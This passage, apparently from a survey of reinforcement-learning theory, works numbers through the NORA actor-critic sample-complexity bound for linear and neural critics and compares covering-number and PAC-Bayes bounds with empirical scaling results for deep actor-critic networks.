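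Recorded data can remove the need for optimism. Tan and colleagues also analyse a version of NORA that starts with a batch of N_off transitions for each step and replaces the confidence set by ordinary fitted iteration on the old and new data together. It keeps the rare updates and the resets. The regret grows by a term of order

√(βH⁴C T²/N_off),

where C is a single-policy concentrability coefficient for the optimal policy. This term is of order √T as long as the batch is at least proportional to T. The learner then only has to solve regressions, which is what deep learning programs already do approximately, but someone must have recorded data that cover the optimal policy.

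They also study a variant whose critic estimates the value of the current policy and refits it in every episode. This is closer to common practice, and it makes the regression targets depend on the actor once more. Its β again depends on the growing policy class, so its guarantee holds only if the critic class is closed under truncated sums.

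## Putting numbers into a bound

NORA, the optimistic actor-critic algorithm from the previous section, makes a good worked example because its theorem applies to both linear and neural critics. If we drop constants and separate factors of ln T, the number of episodes sufficient for an ε-optimal policy is

T = (dH⁵ ln|A| + dH⁴ ln N(1/T)) / ε².

The first term comes from the actor, which has to catch up with the critic after every reset. The second comes from the critic, and N(1/T) is the covering number of the critic class at radius 1/T.

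The radius shrinks with T because rounding errors add up over episodes. In the proof by Tan and colleagues, a cover at radius ρ gives a confidence width of order ln N(ρ) + Tρ. With 20 million episodes, Tρ is 1 if ρ = 1/T, but 2 million if ρ = 0.1, which is far more than the log covering number of a linear critic.

### A linear critic

Suppose a task has ten steps, four actions and a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so returns lie between 0 and 10. The task is a linear MDP with ten features, so d is about 10, and the critics are linear with weight vectors of length at most 10. We want ε = 1, a tenth of the maximum return.

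1. The actor's term is 10 × 10⁵ × ln 4, or 1.39 million.
2. The factor in front of the log covering number is 10 × 10⁴, or 100,000.
3. The ball formula p ln(1 + 2R/ρ) with p = 10, R = 10 and ρ = 1/T gives ln N(1/T) ≤ 10 ln(1 + 20T).
4. Together, T = 1.39 million + 1 million × ln(1 + 20T).

T appears on both sides, so we guess a value, put it into the right-hand side and repeat with the result. Starting from 1 million, this gives 18.2 million, then 21.1 million, then 21.2 million, after which the value barely changes. T is therefore about 21 million episodes, or 210 million transitions.

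The critic's term makes up 93% of the total. It is the larger term whenever ln N exceeds H ln|A|, and here ln N is 199 and H ln|A| is 14. The table shows T for other inputs.

| Change | Episodes | Compared with 21 million |
|---|---|---|
| Eight actions instead of four | 22 million | 1.03 times |
| 20 critic features, d still 10 | 43 million | 2 times |
| 20 critic features, d = 20 | 88 million | 4.1 times |
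| ε = 0.5 | 91 million | 4.3 times |
| H = 20, ε = 2 (still a tenth of the maximum) | 97 million | 4.5 times |
| H = 20, ε still 1 | 410 million | 19 times |

Halving ε slightly more than quadruples T because the longer run also needs a finer cover. In a linear MDP, doubling the number of features normally doubles d as well, so the third row is the realistic case.

*Exploration from a Primal-Dual Lens* provides a cross-check. For linear MDPs, it proves regret of order dH²√T, up to logarithms, for an actor-critic algorithm that explores by adding the critic's starting value to its objective. This corresponds to d²H⁴/ε² episodes, or 1 million here. NORA's critic term would also be 1 million if ln N were 10, the number of features. It is 20 times larger because ln N also includes the factor ln(1 + 20T).

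The estimate of 21 million for T may still be too low. If we count linear functions plus an exploration bonus, as we suggested for NORA in the previous section, the bonus matrix accounts for most of ln N and T rises to roughly 550 million.

### A neural critic

Now suppose the critic is the 72,193-parameter network from the earlier sections. Episodes have H = 1,000 steps, and ε is 100, again a tenth of the maximum return. Six motor commands with 100 settings each give ln|A| = 27.6. No calculated value of d is available for this network, so we assume d = 10.

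The actor's term is 10 × 10¹⁵ × 27.6/10⁴, or 2.8 × 10¹³. The factor in front of ln N is 10 × 10¹²/10⁴, or 10⁹. The earlier grid needed 4,719,105/ρ values per parameter, so at radius 1/T

T = 2.8 × 10¹³ + 10⁹ × 72,193 × ln(4,719,105 T).

Starting from a million episodes, the calculation gives 2.1 × 10¹⁵ and then settles at 3.7 × 10¹⁵, or 3.7 × 10¹⁸ steps. Continuous-control benchmarks commonly give an agent about a million steps, or a thousand episodes of this length, so the bound is nearly four trillion times larger than a typical benchmark budget. A simulator running a million steps per second would take about 118,000 years to reach it.

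A more careful cover would barely help. Each parameter contributes about 51 to ln N. If it contributed only 1, T would still be 10¹⁴, and the actor's term alone is 2.8 × 10¹³. Increasing the radius to 72,193/T, which balances the two parts of the confidence width, reduces T by about a fifth. A cruder estimate of how sensitive the network is to its weights also changes T little. *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (2026) gives a general formula for this sensitivity in ReLU networks. With its unspecified constant set to 1, the formula gives 51 million for this network instead of 4.7 million, which raises T by 5%.

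On a logarithmic scale, the longer horizon accounts for about half of the increase over the linear example. With ε fixed at a tenth of the maximum return, the critic's term grows as H², so going from 10 steps to 1,000 multiplies it by 10,000. The log covering number rises from 199 to 3.7 million, a factor of about 19,000.

The assumption that d = 10 matters much more than any of these adjustments. Under completeness, d is at most the eluder dimension of the critic class, which is the usual way to bound it. But Li, Foster and colleagues (2021) proved in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* that even a class of single ReLU units with D inputs can have an eluder dimension of at least (R/4x)^(D/2), where x is the scale and R limits the weights. As in the keypad example, many points on a sphere can each have their own unit that is positive only near that point, so observing zero at one point rules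 out only that point's unit.

With D = 23 and x at a hundredth of R, the lower bound is about 10¹⁶. NORA's theorem uses x = 1/√T, so the lower bound grows as T^5.75. Because this is faster than T, no number of episodes is enough if we put the lower bound into the formula in place of d. The true d may be much smaller in a particular environment, because it depends on the Bellman errors that can occur there. The 3.7 × 10¹⁵ figure still depends on a value of d that we made up.

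For a language model with a billion parameters, the same 51 per parameter gives a log covering number of about 50 billion, and the model's greater depth would make that number larger. If a whole response counts as one action (H = 1), rewards lie between 0 and 1, d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the critic's term is about 5 × 10¹³ prompt-response pairs.

### A worst case is not a forecast

The theorem gives a number of episodes that is enough for every task with the stated H, d and critic class, provided the assumptions hold. The formula depends on the task only through these quantities. A particular task may need fewer episodes, so a benchmark agent that succeeds after a million steps does not contradict the theorem.

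In the five-cell corridor with two actions, using a table as the critic gives d = 10 and ln N(1/T) = 10 ln(5T), since each value lies between 0 and 10. With ε = 1, T comes to 19 million episodes. A program that records where each action leads from each cell should find the way to the charger in a few dozen episodes.

The difference has two causes:

- The bound is loose even for the hardest task of this size. For tables, theorists have matching upper and lower bounds on regret, and these put the hardest task with ten state-action pairs and ten steps at around 10,000 episodes, up to constants and logarithms. NORA's bound is about 1,900 times larger. The number of pairs enters it twice, through d and through ln N, which adds a factor of ten. It also grows as H⁴ instead of H³, which adds another factor of ten, and most of the rest is the logarithm ln(5T).
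- The corridor is not the hardest task of its size. Going right succeeds nine times in ten, so a few tries in each cell reveal the direction. In the hardest tasks, a good action differs from a bad one only by a small change in probability, which takes many episodes to detect.

A sharper proof can remove the first cause but not the second, because a bound that depends only on H, d and ln N must hold for even the hardest task with those values. Predicting the learning time for a given task requires more information, such as how much better its good actions are than its bad ones. The next section examines possible reasons why trained networks need so many fewer samples than the bound.

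### Checks for a published bound

The worked examples suggest several things to check before using a number from a theorem:

- **Units.** NORA's theorem counts episodes, while the regression bounds for fixed data count transitions. In the neural example the two differ by a factor of 1,000. Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, count a prompt together with its whole response as one sample.
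- **Reward scale.** GOLF's bound, H²d ln N/ε², assumes that the total reward of an episode is at most 1. To apply it to the linear example, we have to divide returns by 10, so ε becomes 0.1 and the bound is 20 million, in agreement with NORA's critic term. If we left ε at 1, we would get 199,000.
- **The power of ε.** At ε = 1 the power of ε has no effect. A method from 2020 that Tan and colleagues list for comparison needs d³H¹⁵ ln|A|/ε¹¹ episodes, so halving ε multiplies its bound by 2,048.
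- **Hidden logarithms.** Putting back the factors of ln T and the other terms inside β, with δ = 0.05, raises the linear count from 21 million to about 590 million. Some summaries drop even more. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) quotes NORA's bound without ln|A|, which is harmless with four actions but would shrink the actor's term in the neural example by a factor of 28.
- **Hidden constants.** In NORA's proof, the actor's term in the sample count has a constant of 8, while the constant in β is left unspecified. Turning regret into a sample count can also hide a factor. If regret is √(aT) + √(bT), then reaching ε takes (√a + √b)²/ε² episodes, which can be up to twice (a + b)/ε². In the linear example this raises 21 million to 32 million.
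- **Cover radius.** If we used a radius of 0.1 instead of 1/T, the linear count would fall to 6.7 million, but the proof would no longer work. We also need to know whether ln N refers to the critics for one step, as assumed here, or to all H steps together, which would make it ten times as large in the linear example.
- **Distance.** The network formula in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* uses an average (L²) distance over inputs. The argument for a changing actor needs the largest gap instead, so the two are not interchangeable.
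- **The meaning of d.** In NORA's theorem, d is the Bellman eluder dimension, while in *Exploration from a Primal-Dual Lens* it is the number of features. Su and Wu use it for the "effective dimension" of the parameters being trained, and mention the rank of a LoRA adapter as an example. LoRA trains a product of two thin matrices that is added to a fixed weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 trainable weights, and a grid over the weights would have to cover all of them, not 8.
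- **The theorem behind the abstract.** In the abstract of their paper, Tan and colleagues state that the version without optimism needs about C dH⁴/ε² recorded samples, where C measures how well the data cover the optimal policy. The regret bound in the theorem implies C βH⁴/ε² instead. For linear critics, β and d are the same up to logarithms. In the neural example, β is about 3.7 million and d is 10.
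- **Computation.** A sample count leaves out computing time, as the previous section noted for NORA. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* describes the constrained planning that NORA relies on as the strongest form of optimisation oracle.
- **The loss at a realistic budget.** We can fix T and solve the formula for ε. In the linear example, the bound on the loss per episode drops below 10, the most anyone can lose, only after about 164,000 episodes. For the neural critic with a thousand episodes, it allows a loss of about 130 million per episode in a task where the maximum return is 1,000.

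## Comparing the bounds with deep networks in practice

If a sample-size bound is proportional to ln N, a neural critic with ten times as many parameters needs about ten times as much data for the same guarantee. That amount is sufficient but may not be necessary, though the bound still suggests that larger networks should learn more slowly. Researchers can test this by enlarging the networks while keeping the amount of experience fixed.

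### Enlarging the critic

Many of these experiments use soft actor-critic (SAC). It stores transitions in a replay buffer and reuses them, fits two critics to targets built from the lower of their two values, and trains the actor to give higher probability to actions with high critic values while staying somewhat random. The tasks involve controlling simulated robots, and training is usually limited to a million steps.

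Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) widened the actor and the critic together from 0.1 million to 17 million parameters on three humanoid tasks. With plain fully connected networks, returns fell as the networks grew, as parameter counting would suggest. With their SimBa architecture, returns rose over the whole range. SimBa standardises each input with a running mean and variance, adds each block's input to its output (a residual connection), and uses layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to zero mean and unit variance. On hard humanoid and dog tasks with a maximum return of 1,000, adding residual connections to a plain network raised the average return by 50 points, layer normalisation by 150, and all the components together by 550. A grid over the weights gives networks of equal size similar log covering numbers, so it can't explain why SimBa improves with size while plain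 networks get worse.

*Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski et al., 2024) trained over 15,000 agents to develop the BRO algorithm. It combined five critic sizes, from 0.55 million to 26 million parameters, with five replay ratios (the number of gradient updates per environment step) from 1 to 15. Performance rose with critic size and levelled off near 5 million parameters, or about five for every transition the agent saw. The largest critic with a replay ratio of 1 did much better than a small critic with a ratio of 15, and took a third of the time.

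BRO's critic, BroNet, uses layer normalisation after each layer. The algorithm also shrinks the weights slightly at every update (weight decay), periodically resets the network to random weights, and explores optimistically. Putting the large critic into standard SAC gave weak results. On the dog tasks, Nauman and colleagues kept the rest of BRO and compared three critic networks:

| Critic network | Final return | Average Q-value | Bellman error on sampled transitions |
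|---|---|---|---|
| BroNet | 764 | 58 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation | 74 | 154 | 43,100 |
| Plain | 167 | 120,000 | 60 million |

With rewards of at most 1 and the usual discount of 0.99, no true value exceeds about 100, so the plain critic's average value estimate was over a thousand times too high.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) constrain the network further in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their SimbaV2 rescales weight vectors to length 1 after every gradient step, does the same to each layer's activations, and predicts a distribution over returns instead of a single value. They widened the critic from 0.3 million to 17.8 million parameters, a 59-fold increase that should raise the regression bound on the critic's root-mean-square error almost eightfold. On five hard humanoid tasks, SimBa and SimbaV2 did about equally well at the smallest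 size, but as the critic grew, SimBa levelled off while SimbaV2 kept improving.

Two papers from 2026 report similar results with some qualifications. *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* finds that widening both networks from 128 to 1,024 units on nine control tasks generally raised returns, with smaller gains at the larger sizes. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* fits curves to small runs of an actor-critic algorithm in two games, Starpilot and Craftax. The curves predicted the performance and the best allocation of resources for runs with up to a hundred times as much computation. In Craftax, however, the best model size did not rise steadily with the computation budget. Unlike a covering-number bound, these curves can predict learning in a game because researchers fitted them to that game.

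### Actors behave differently

The actor and the critic mattered about equally in the earlier covering calculation for a pair of small networks, but in experiments, enlarging the actor has had quite different effects from enlarging the critic.

When Lee and colleagues varied the sizes of SimBa's actor and critic separately, a wider or deeper critic generally raised returns, while a larger actor tended to lower them. They suggest that the actor may have a simpler function to learn. Nauman and colleagues also found no benefit from a larger actor. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) tests a much larger range of actor sizes, from 290,000 to 2.7 million parameters, and up to 106 million on humanoid tasks, while keeping the critic the same size. Its actor produces an action by gradually removing noise. Training still worked with the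 same settings as the actor grew, but performance didn't improve much.

Shrinking the actor can also hurt performance. In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) kept SAC's critics at two layers of 256 units and cut the actor to 32%, 5% and 1% of its default number of weights. They measured overfitting as the ratio of the critic's Bellman error on 11,000 transitions from a separate standard run to its error on the agent's own data. As the actor shrank, returns fell and this ratio rose. By parameter counting, cutting the actor to 1% of its weights should roughly halve the log covering number of the state values, so the critic should have overfitted less.

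Two further experiments indicate that the data were a large part of the problem. A full-size actor did worse when it learned from data collected by a small actor, and the smallest actor generally did better when a full-size actor collected part of its data. Small actors also had less random policies, and their critics underestimated values. When Mastikhina and colleagues replaced the lower of the two critic values with the average or the higher one, small actors recovered much of the lost performance, and on one task, hopper-hop, they beat the default full-size agent. The study's overfitting measure also partly reflects coverage, because the validation transitions come from a different agent and include states that a small actor may rarely visit.

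In language-model post-training, researchers have managed to shrink the critic. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) uses critics with 0.6 billion parameters to train an actor with 8 billion. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) gives the critic evidence that the actor doesn't see. With critics smaller than the actor, its method reached overall accuracies of 47.8% and 49.9% on two base models, higher than PPO with actor-sized critics. The extra information helped these critics more than extra parameters did, since their explained variance (the share of the variation in returns that they predicted) was 0.655 and 0.632, against 0.446 and 0.564 for PPO's larger critics.

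### Separating capacity from data

A larger network may do better because it learns more from the same data or because it collects better data. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, separated the two effects in tasks where simulated robots have to reach given goals. Their critic learns, without Bellman targets, to tell whether a goal state came later in the same episode as a given state and action or from another episode. The actor maximises the critic's score.

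In one set of experiments, increasing the depth of the actor and critic from the usual 4 layers to 64, with residual connections and layer normalisation, improved performance by a factor of 2 to 5 on manipulation tasks, over 20 on long mazes and over 50 on some humanoid tasks. The gains often came in jumps. A humanoid with 4-layer networks fell or threw itself toward the goal, while one with 16-layer networks walked upright. In one humanoid maze, performance continued to improve up to 1,024 layers, though training was unstable at that depth unless the actor stayed at 512. Networks with 8 layers of 256 units outperformed those with 4 layers of 2,048 units in all three environments compared, despite having far fewer parameters.

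Wang and colleagues trained three networks at once to separate the effect of data from that of capacity. A collector network acted in the environment and filled a replay buffer, and a deep and a shallow learner trained only on that buffer. When the collector was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one in all three environments, although both had the same data. This goes against the idea that a larger function class needs more data. When the collector was shallow, both learners did poorly, which fits the theory well, because a larger class doesn't make up for states missing from the data.

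These gains depend on the algorithm. SAC and two other methods that learn from Bellman targets performed no better, or worse, with more than 4 layers. In preliminary tests on fixed datasets, Wang and colleagues found little evidence that depth helped their own method. Whether depth mattered more in the actor or the critic also varied by task. A deeper critic mattered more for pushing an object with a robot arm, a deeper actor mattered more in a large maze, and the humanoid needed both.

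### Overfitting and loss of plasticity

Critics do overfit their replay data. In 2023, Qiyang Li and co-workers compared several explanations for why SAC-style agents fail at high replay ratios and found that a high Bellman error on held-out transitions was the best predictor of failure. But overfitting doesn't always grow with network size. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) reports that, in small networks, increasing the batch size (the number of transitions in each gradient update) lowered the Bellman error on the training data but raised it on validation data. Larger networks could use larger batches before this happened.

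The paper traces the effect to the targets using a "passive" critic, a second network that fits the main critic's targets but has no influence on them. Widening either network lowered the validation error, but widening the main critic helped much more, probably because small critics produce targets that generalise badly. In the regression bound, a richer class of old critics only increases the log covering number. Targets that are easier to learn improve the bound only if they reduce the approximation error.

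High replay ratios also cause loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to fit new targets after long training. In 2022, Nikishin and co-workers showed that agents can overfit their earliest experience and that periodic resets help. In tests by Lee and colleagues, BRO without resets failed to learn useful behaviour at any replay ratio, while SimBa without resets improved as the ratio rose from 2 to 16. In the later SimbaV2 experiments, however, SimBa without resets levelled off at a ratio of 2 on the hard dog and humanoid tasks and at 1 on the second humanoid benchmark. SimbaV2 improved up to a ratio of 8, where its average score on 57 tasks was 0.911, compared with 0.892 at a ratio of 2. Resets slightly hurt it.

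The covering arguments don't account for loss of plasticity because they assume that the algorithm finds the critic in F with the lowest loss. More gradient steps should bring the algorithm closer to that critic, so the replay ratio doesn't appear in the bounds. In practice, a network's current weights limit which functions it can still learn. Loss of plasticity is a failure of optimisation, so it is weak evidence that large classes need more data.

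### Does normalisation shrink the cover?

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its largest stretching factor, which limits the network's Lipschitz constant. It matches the theory's assumptions more closely than any other regulariser in these experiments, but its results are mixed. In the table above, the spectrally normalised critic's values stayed much closer to the true range than the plain critic's, but its final return was lower. In the SimBa comparison on hard tasks, which standardised the inputs for every network, spectrally normalised critics improved with size, while plain ones didn't.

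Limiting the Lipschitz constant changes the covering number much less than it changes training. In the earlier calculation for continuous actions, raising the critic's Lipschitz constant from 1 to 65,536 increased the total log covering number by less than a third. Limiting the constant doesn't shrink the norm-based bounds of 2017 much either, because they depend on both the product of the spectral norms and the distance of each matrix from a reference point chosen in advance, such as its starting weights. A 256 × 256 matrix can have spectral norm 1 and still have 256 rows of length 1. If the reference point is zero, its distance factor is 256², or 65,536, which equals the number of weights in the matrix. At radius 0.1 the bound multiplies this factor by 100, giving about 6.6 million, which already exceeds the 1.28 million from the simple grid. If the reference point is instead the starting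 weights, and training moves each row by only a sixteenth of its length, the factor falls to 256 and the norm-based bound becomes much smaller than the parameter count.

Normalisation has a larger effect on B, the range of the critic's outputs. The plain critic's average value of 120,000 would raise the factor B² in the regression bound more than a millionfold. Clipping the outputs would keep B small in a theorem, but it doesn't make training stable.

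### Why uniform bounds can fail for networks

All the covering arguments in the earlier sections rely on uniform convergence. In 2017, Zhang and co-workers showed that uniform convergence can be a poor way to explain how deep networks generalise. They trained standard image classifiers on 50,000 images with random labels, and the networks fitted the labels perfectly, although no classifier can predict random labels on new images better than chance. With the correct labels, a network of about 1.6 million parameters also fitted the training set perfectly and classified about 86% of new images correctly without explicit regularisation.

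A class that can fit any labelling of the sample contains functions with zero training error and chance-level true error. A uniform bound over that class must hold for those functions too, so it is vacuous whatever the true labels are. The experiment doesn't rule out bounds that depend on the trained weights, and it prompted many of the norm-based bounds from the same period.

Nagarajan and Kolter challenged those in 2019. They measured the norms in several such bounds and found that they grew with the training set, so quickly that the bounds got worse with more data. They also constructed a classification problem where uniform convergence fails even if the class contains only the functions that the algorithm typically learns. A simplified version works as follows:

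1. Each input has one signal coordinate, equal to 0.0158 times its label (+1 or −1), and a million random noise coordinates that together have length about 1.
2. The learner multiplies each of 1,000 training inputs by its label and adds them up to get its weight vector.
3. On a new input, the signal contributes 0.25 toward the correct label and the noise a random amount of about 0.03, so the classifier almost never makes a mistake.
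4. Reverse the sign of all the noise in the training set, keeping the signals and labels. Each reversed input now overlaps with its original by −1, which outweighs the 0.25, so the classifier gets all 1,000 wrong.

The noise is symmetric, so the reversed training set is as likely as the original. Any collection of training sets with total probability above one half must therefore contain some set and its reversal. The classifier learned from one has almost no true error, but its measured error on the other is 100%. A uniform bound that covers both sets must allow a gap of nearly 1 between true and measured error, even though this learner generalises almost perfectly.

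In 2020, Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy replied that a proof can apply uniform convergence to a simpler stand-in for the learned function. Here, setting the noise weights to zero gives a stand-in with a single weight, which is easy to analyse and barely changes predictions on new inputs. The proof then has to bound the difference between the stand-in and the learned classifier separately.

These results concern classification with fixed labels. The objection to uniform convergence also applies to reinforcement learning, because a proof that reuses data must hold uniformly over old critics and policies as well. It matters most when a network has enough parameters to fit its data in many ways. SimbaV2's largest critic, for example, had about 18 parameters per transition. A linear critic with ten features and a million transitions has far less freedom to fit its data, and uniform convergence works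 well for it.

### Bounds that use more than the parameter count

A localised cover can tighten a bound by including only the functions close to the target, since the regression soon rules out the rest. The log covering number of a ball of radius 2ρ in p dimensions by balls of radius ρ is at most p ln 5, or 1.6 per parameter, however small ρ is. For the linear critic in the previous section, this would replace 199 by 16. If the limit of 1.6 per parameter also held for the neural critic, its log covering number would fall from 3.7 million to 116,000, and the number of episodes from 3.7 × 10¹⁵ to about 1.4 × 10¹⁴. The number of parameters would still dominate the bound.

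Effective dimension counts only the feature directions that matter. For linear regression with a penalty λ on large weights, it is the sum of vᵢ/(vᵢ + λ), where vᵢ is the average squared size of the features along direction i. If a critic's last hidden layer has 256 units, vᵢ = 1/i² and λ = 0.01, the effective dimension is about 15. This calculation treats the features as fixed, so if the network learned them from the same transitions used to fit the last layer, the proof also has to account for the earlier layers.

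PAC-Bayes bounds measure how far training has moved the network from a starting guess. One chooses a probability distribution over functions, the prior, before seeing the data, and a second one, the posterior, afterwards. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average true loss ≤ average measured loss + √((KL + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)),

where the averages are over the posterior and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from prior to posterior. If the prior is uniform over N functions and the posterior picks one of them, KL is ln N, much as in the finite-class bound. With a normal distribution of standard deviation σ around the weights in both cases, KL is the squared distance between the two centres divided by 2σ².

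Suppose training moves the weights of the 72,193-parameter critic by a total distance of 2, and adding random noise of 0.01 to every weight barely changes its loss. Then the KL divergence is 20,000. With a million independent transitions and losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap between true and measured loss is at most about 0.1. Replacing the KL divergence with the grid's 1.28 million would raise this limit to 0.8. For a critic in fitted iteration, the bound would also have to account for the old networks that produced the targets.

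In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy used PAC-Bayes bounds to prove error limits of 16% to 22% for networks that sorted handwritten digits into two groups, compared with actual error rates of around 3%. In 2025, Zitouni and co-workers extended the approach to reinforcement learning with a bound that allows for dependence between successive transitions, and reported non-vacuous values for SAC on continuous-control tasks. These bounds can certify a policy after training, but they don't predict how many samples training will need, because the KL term depends on the trained weights.

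### What the theory papers tested

Nobody runs the exact algorithms in these theorems with neural networks. We can see why from NORA, the optimistic algorithm by Tan and colleagues. Suppose we ran it with the 72,193-parameter critic on a thousand episodes of a benchmark, setting β to the log covering number at radius 1/1,000, about 1.6 million. NORA rebuilds its set of plausible critics only when the current critic's excess loss at some step reaches 5H²β. A thousand episodes give a thousand transitions per step, each with a squared error of at most about H², so the excess loss at any step is at most about 1,000H², or 1/8,000 of the threshold. The optimistic critic would keep giving every action the maximum value, and the actor would choose at random for the whole run.

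In their experiments on a version of Tetris built as a linear MDP, Tan and colleagues replaced this form of optimism with an explicit exploration bonus for a linear critic, and they didn't clip the critic's values. Without clipping, the sum of past critics stays simple, so even DOUHUA, the version without rare updates, meets the conditions of its theorem. Over 30 trials, DOUHUA did better than a standard greedy learner with the same kind of bonus. NORA did slightly worse than that learner, though its regret still grew roughly as √T. The experiment supports the √T rate but removes the difficulty that NORA was designed to solve.

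Their neural experiment used AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, and let the agents learn from recorded data first. Two variants of their hybrid algorithms used SAC's actor update and had no pessimism. The variant that aims at Q* also dropped the actor resets and replaced the maximum over all actions with the highest critic value among ten sampled actions. It outperformed Cal-QL, an established method for this setting, while the variant that evaluates the current policy did slightly worse than Cal-QL. Switching off the pessimistic penalties in Cal-QL's published code reproduces the better variant. The result is evidence from one maze that an agent with recorded data can do without pessimism, but the experiment doesn't test rare updates or resets.

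The other papers leave similar gaps. The theorem in *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes* assumes known features and a linear MDP. The paper's noisy critic carries over easily to neural networks, and an extension to Atari games performed comparably to two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, but the covering calculation for ten linear features doesn't apply to those networks.

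*Breaking the Computational Barrier* analyses an algorithm that learns a model of the environment, adds a bonus for uncertain actions and updates the actor backwards from the last step. The algorithm needs only ordinary supervised learning and avoids searching over all plausible critics. The bound is of order H⁵d³|A|² ln|Θ|/ε² episodes, where Θ is the class of models, which the proof assumes is finite for simplicity. With H = 1,000, d = 10, two actions, ln|Θ| equal to a million and ε = 100, this expression gives 4 × 10²⁰ episodes. A practical variant still outperformed the baselines on most of the standard Gym benchmark tasks tested.

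Huang and colleagues, whose sigmoid critics attain the smoothness rates discussed earlier, penalise the critic's derivatives of order three or more in their theory, but they tested what they call a first-order implementation. Across 100 repetitions in each of two small simulated environments, it earned higher average returns than both a random policy and a polynomial critic. On six recorded control datasets, the neural critic predicted better on average than a linear one, but whether it predicted better than a quadratic critic depended on the dataset.
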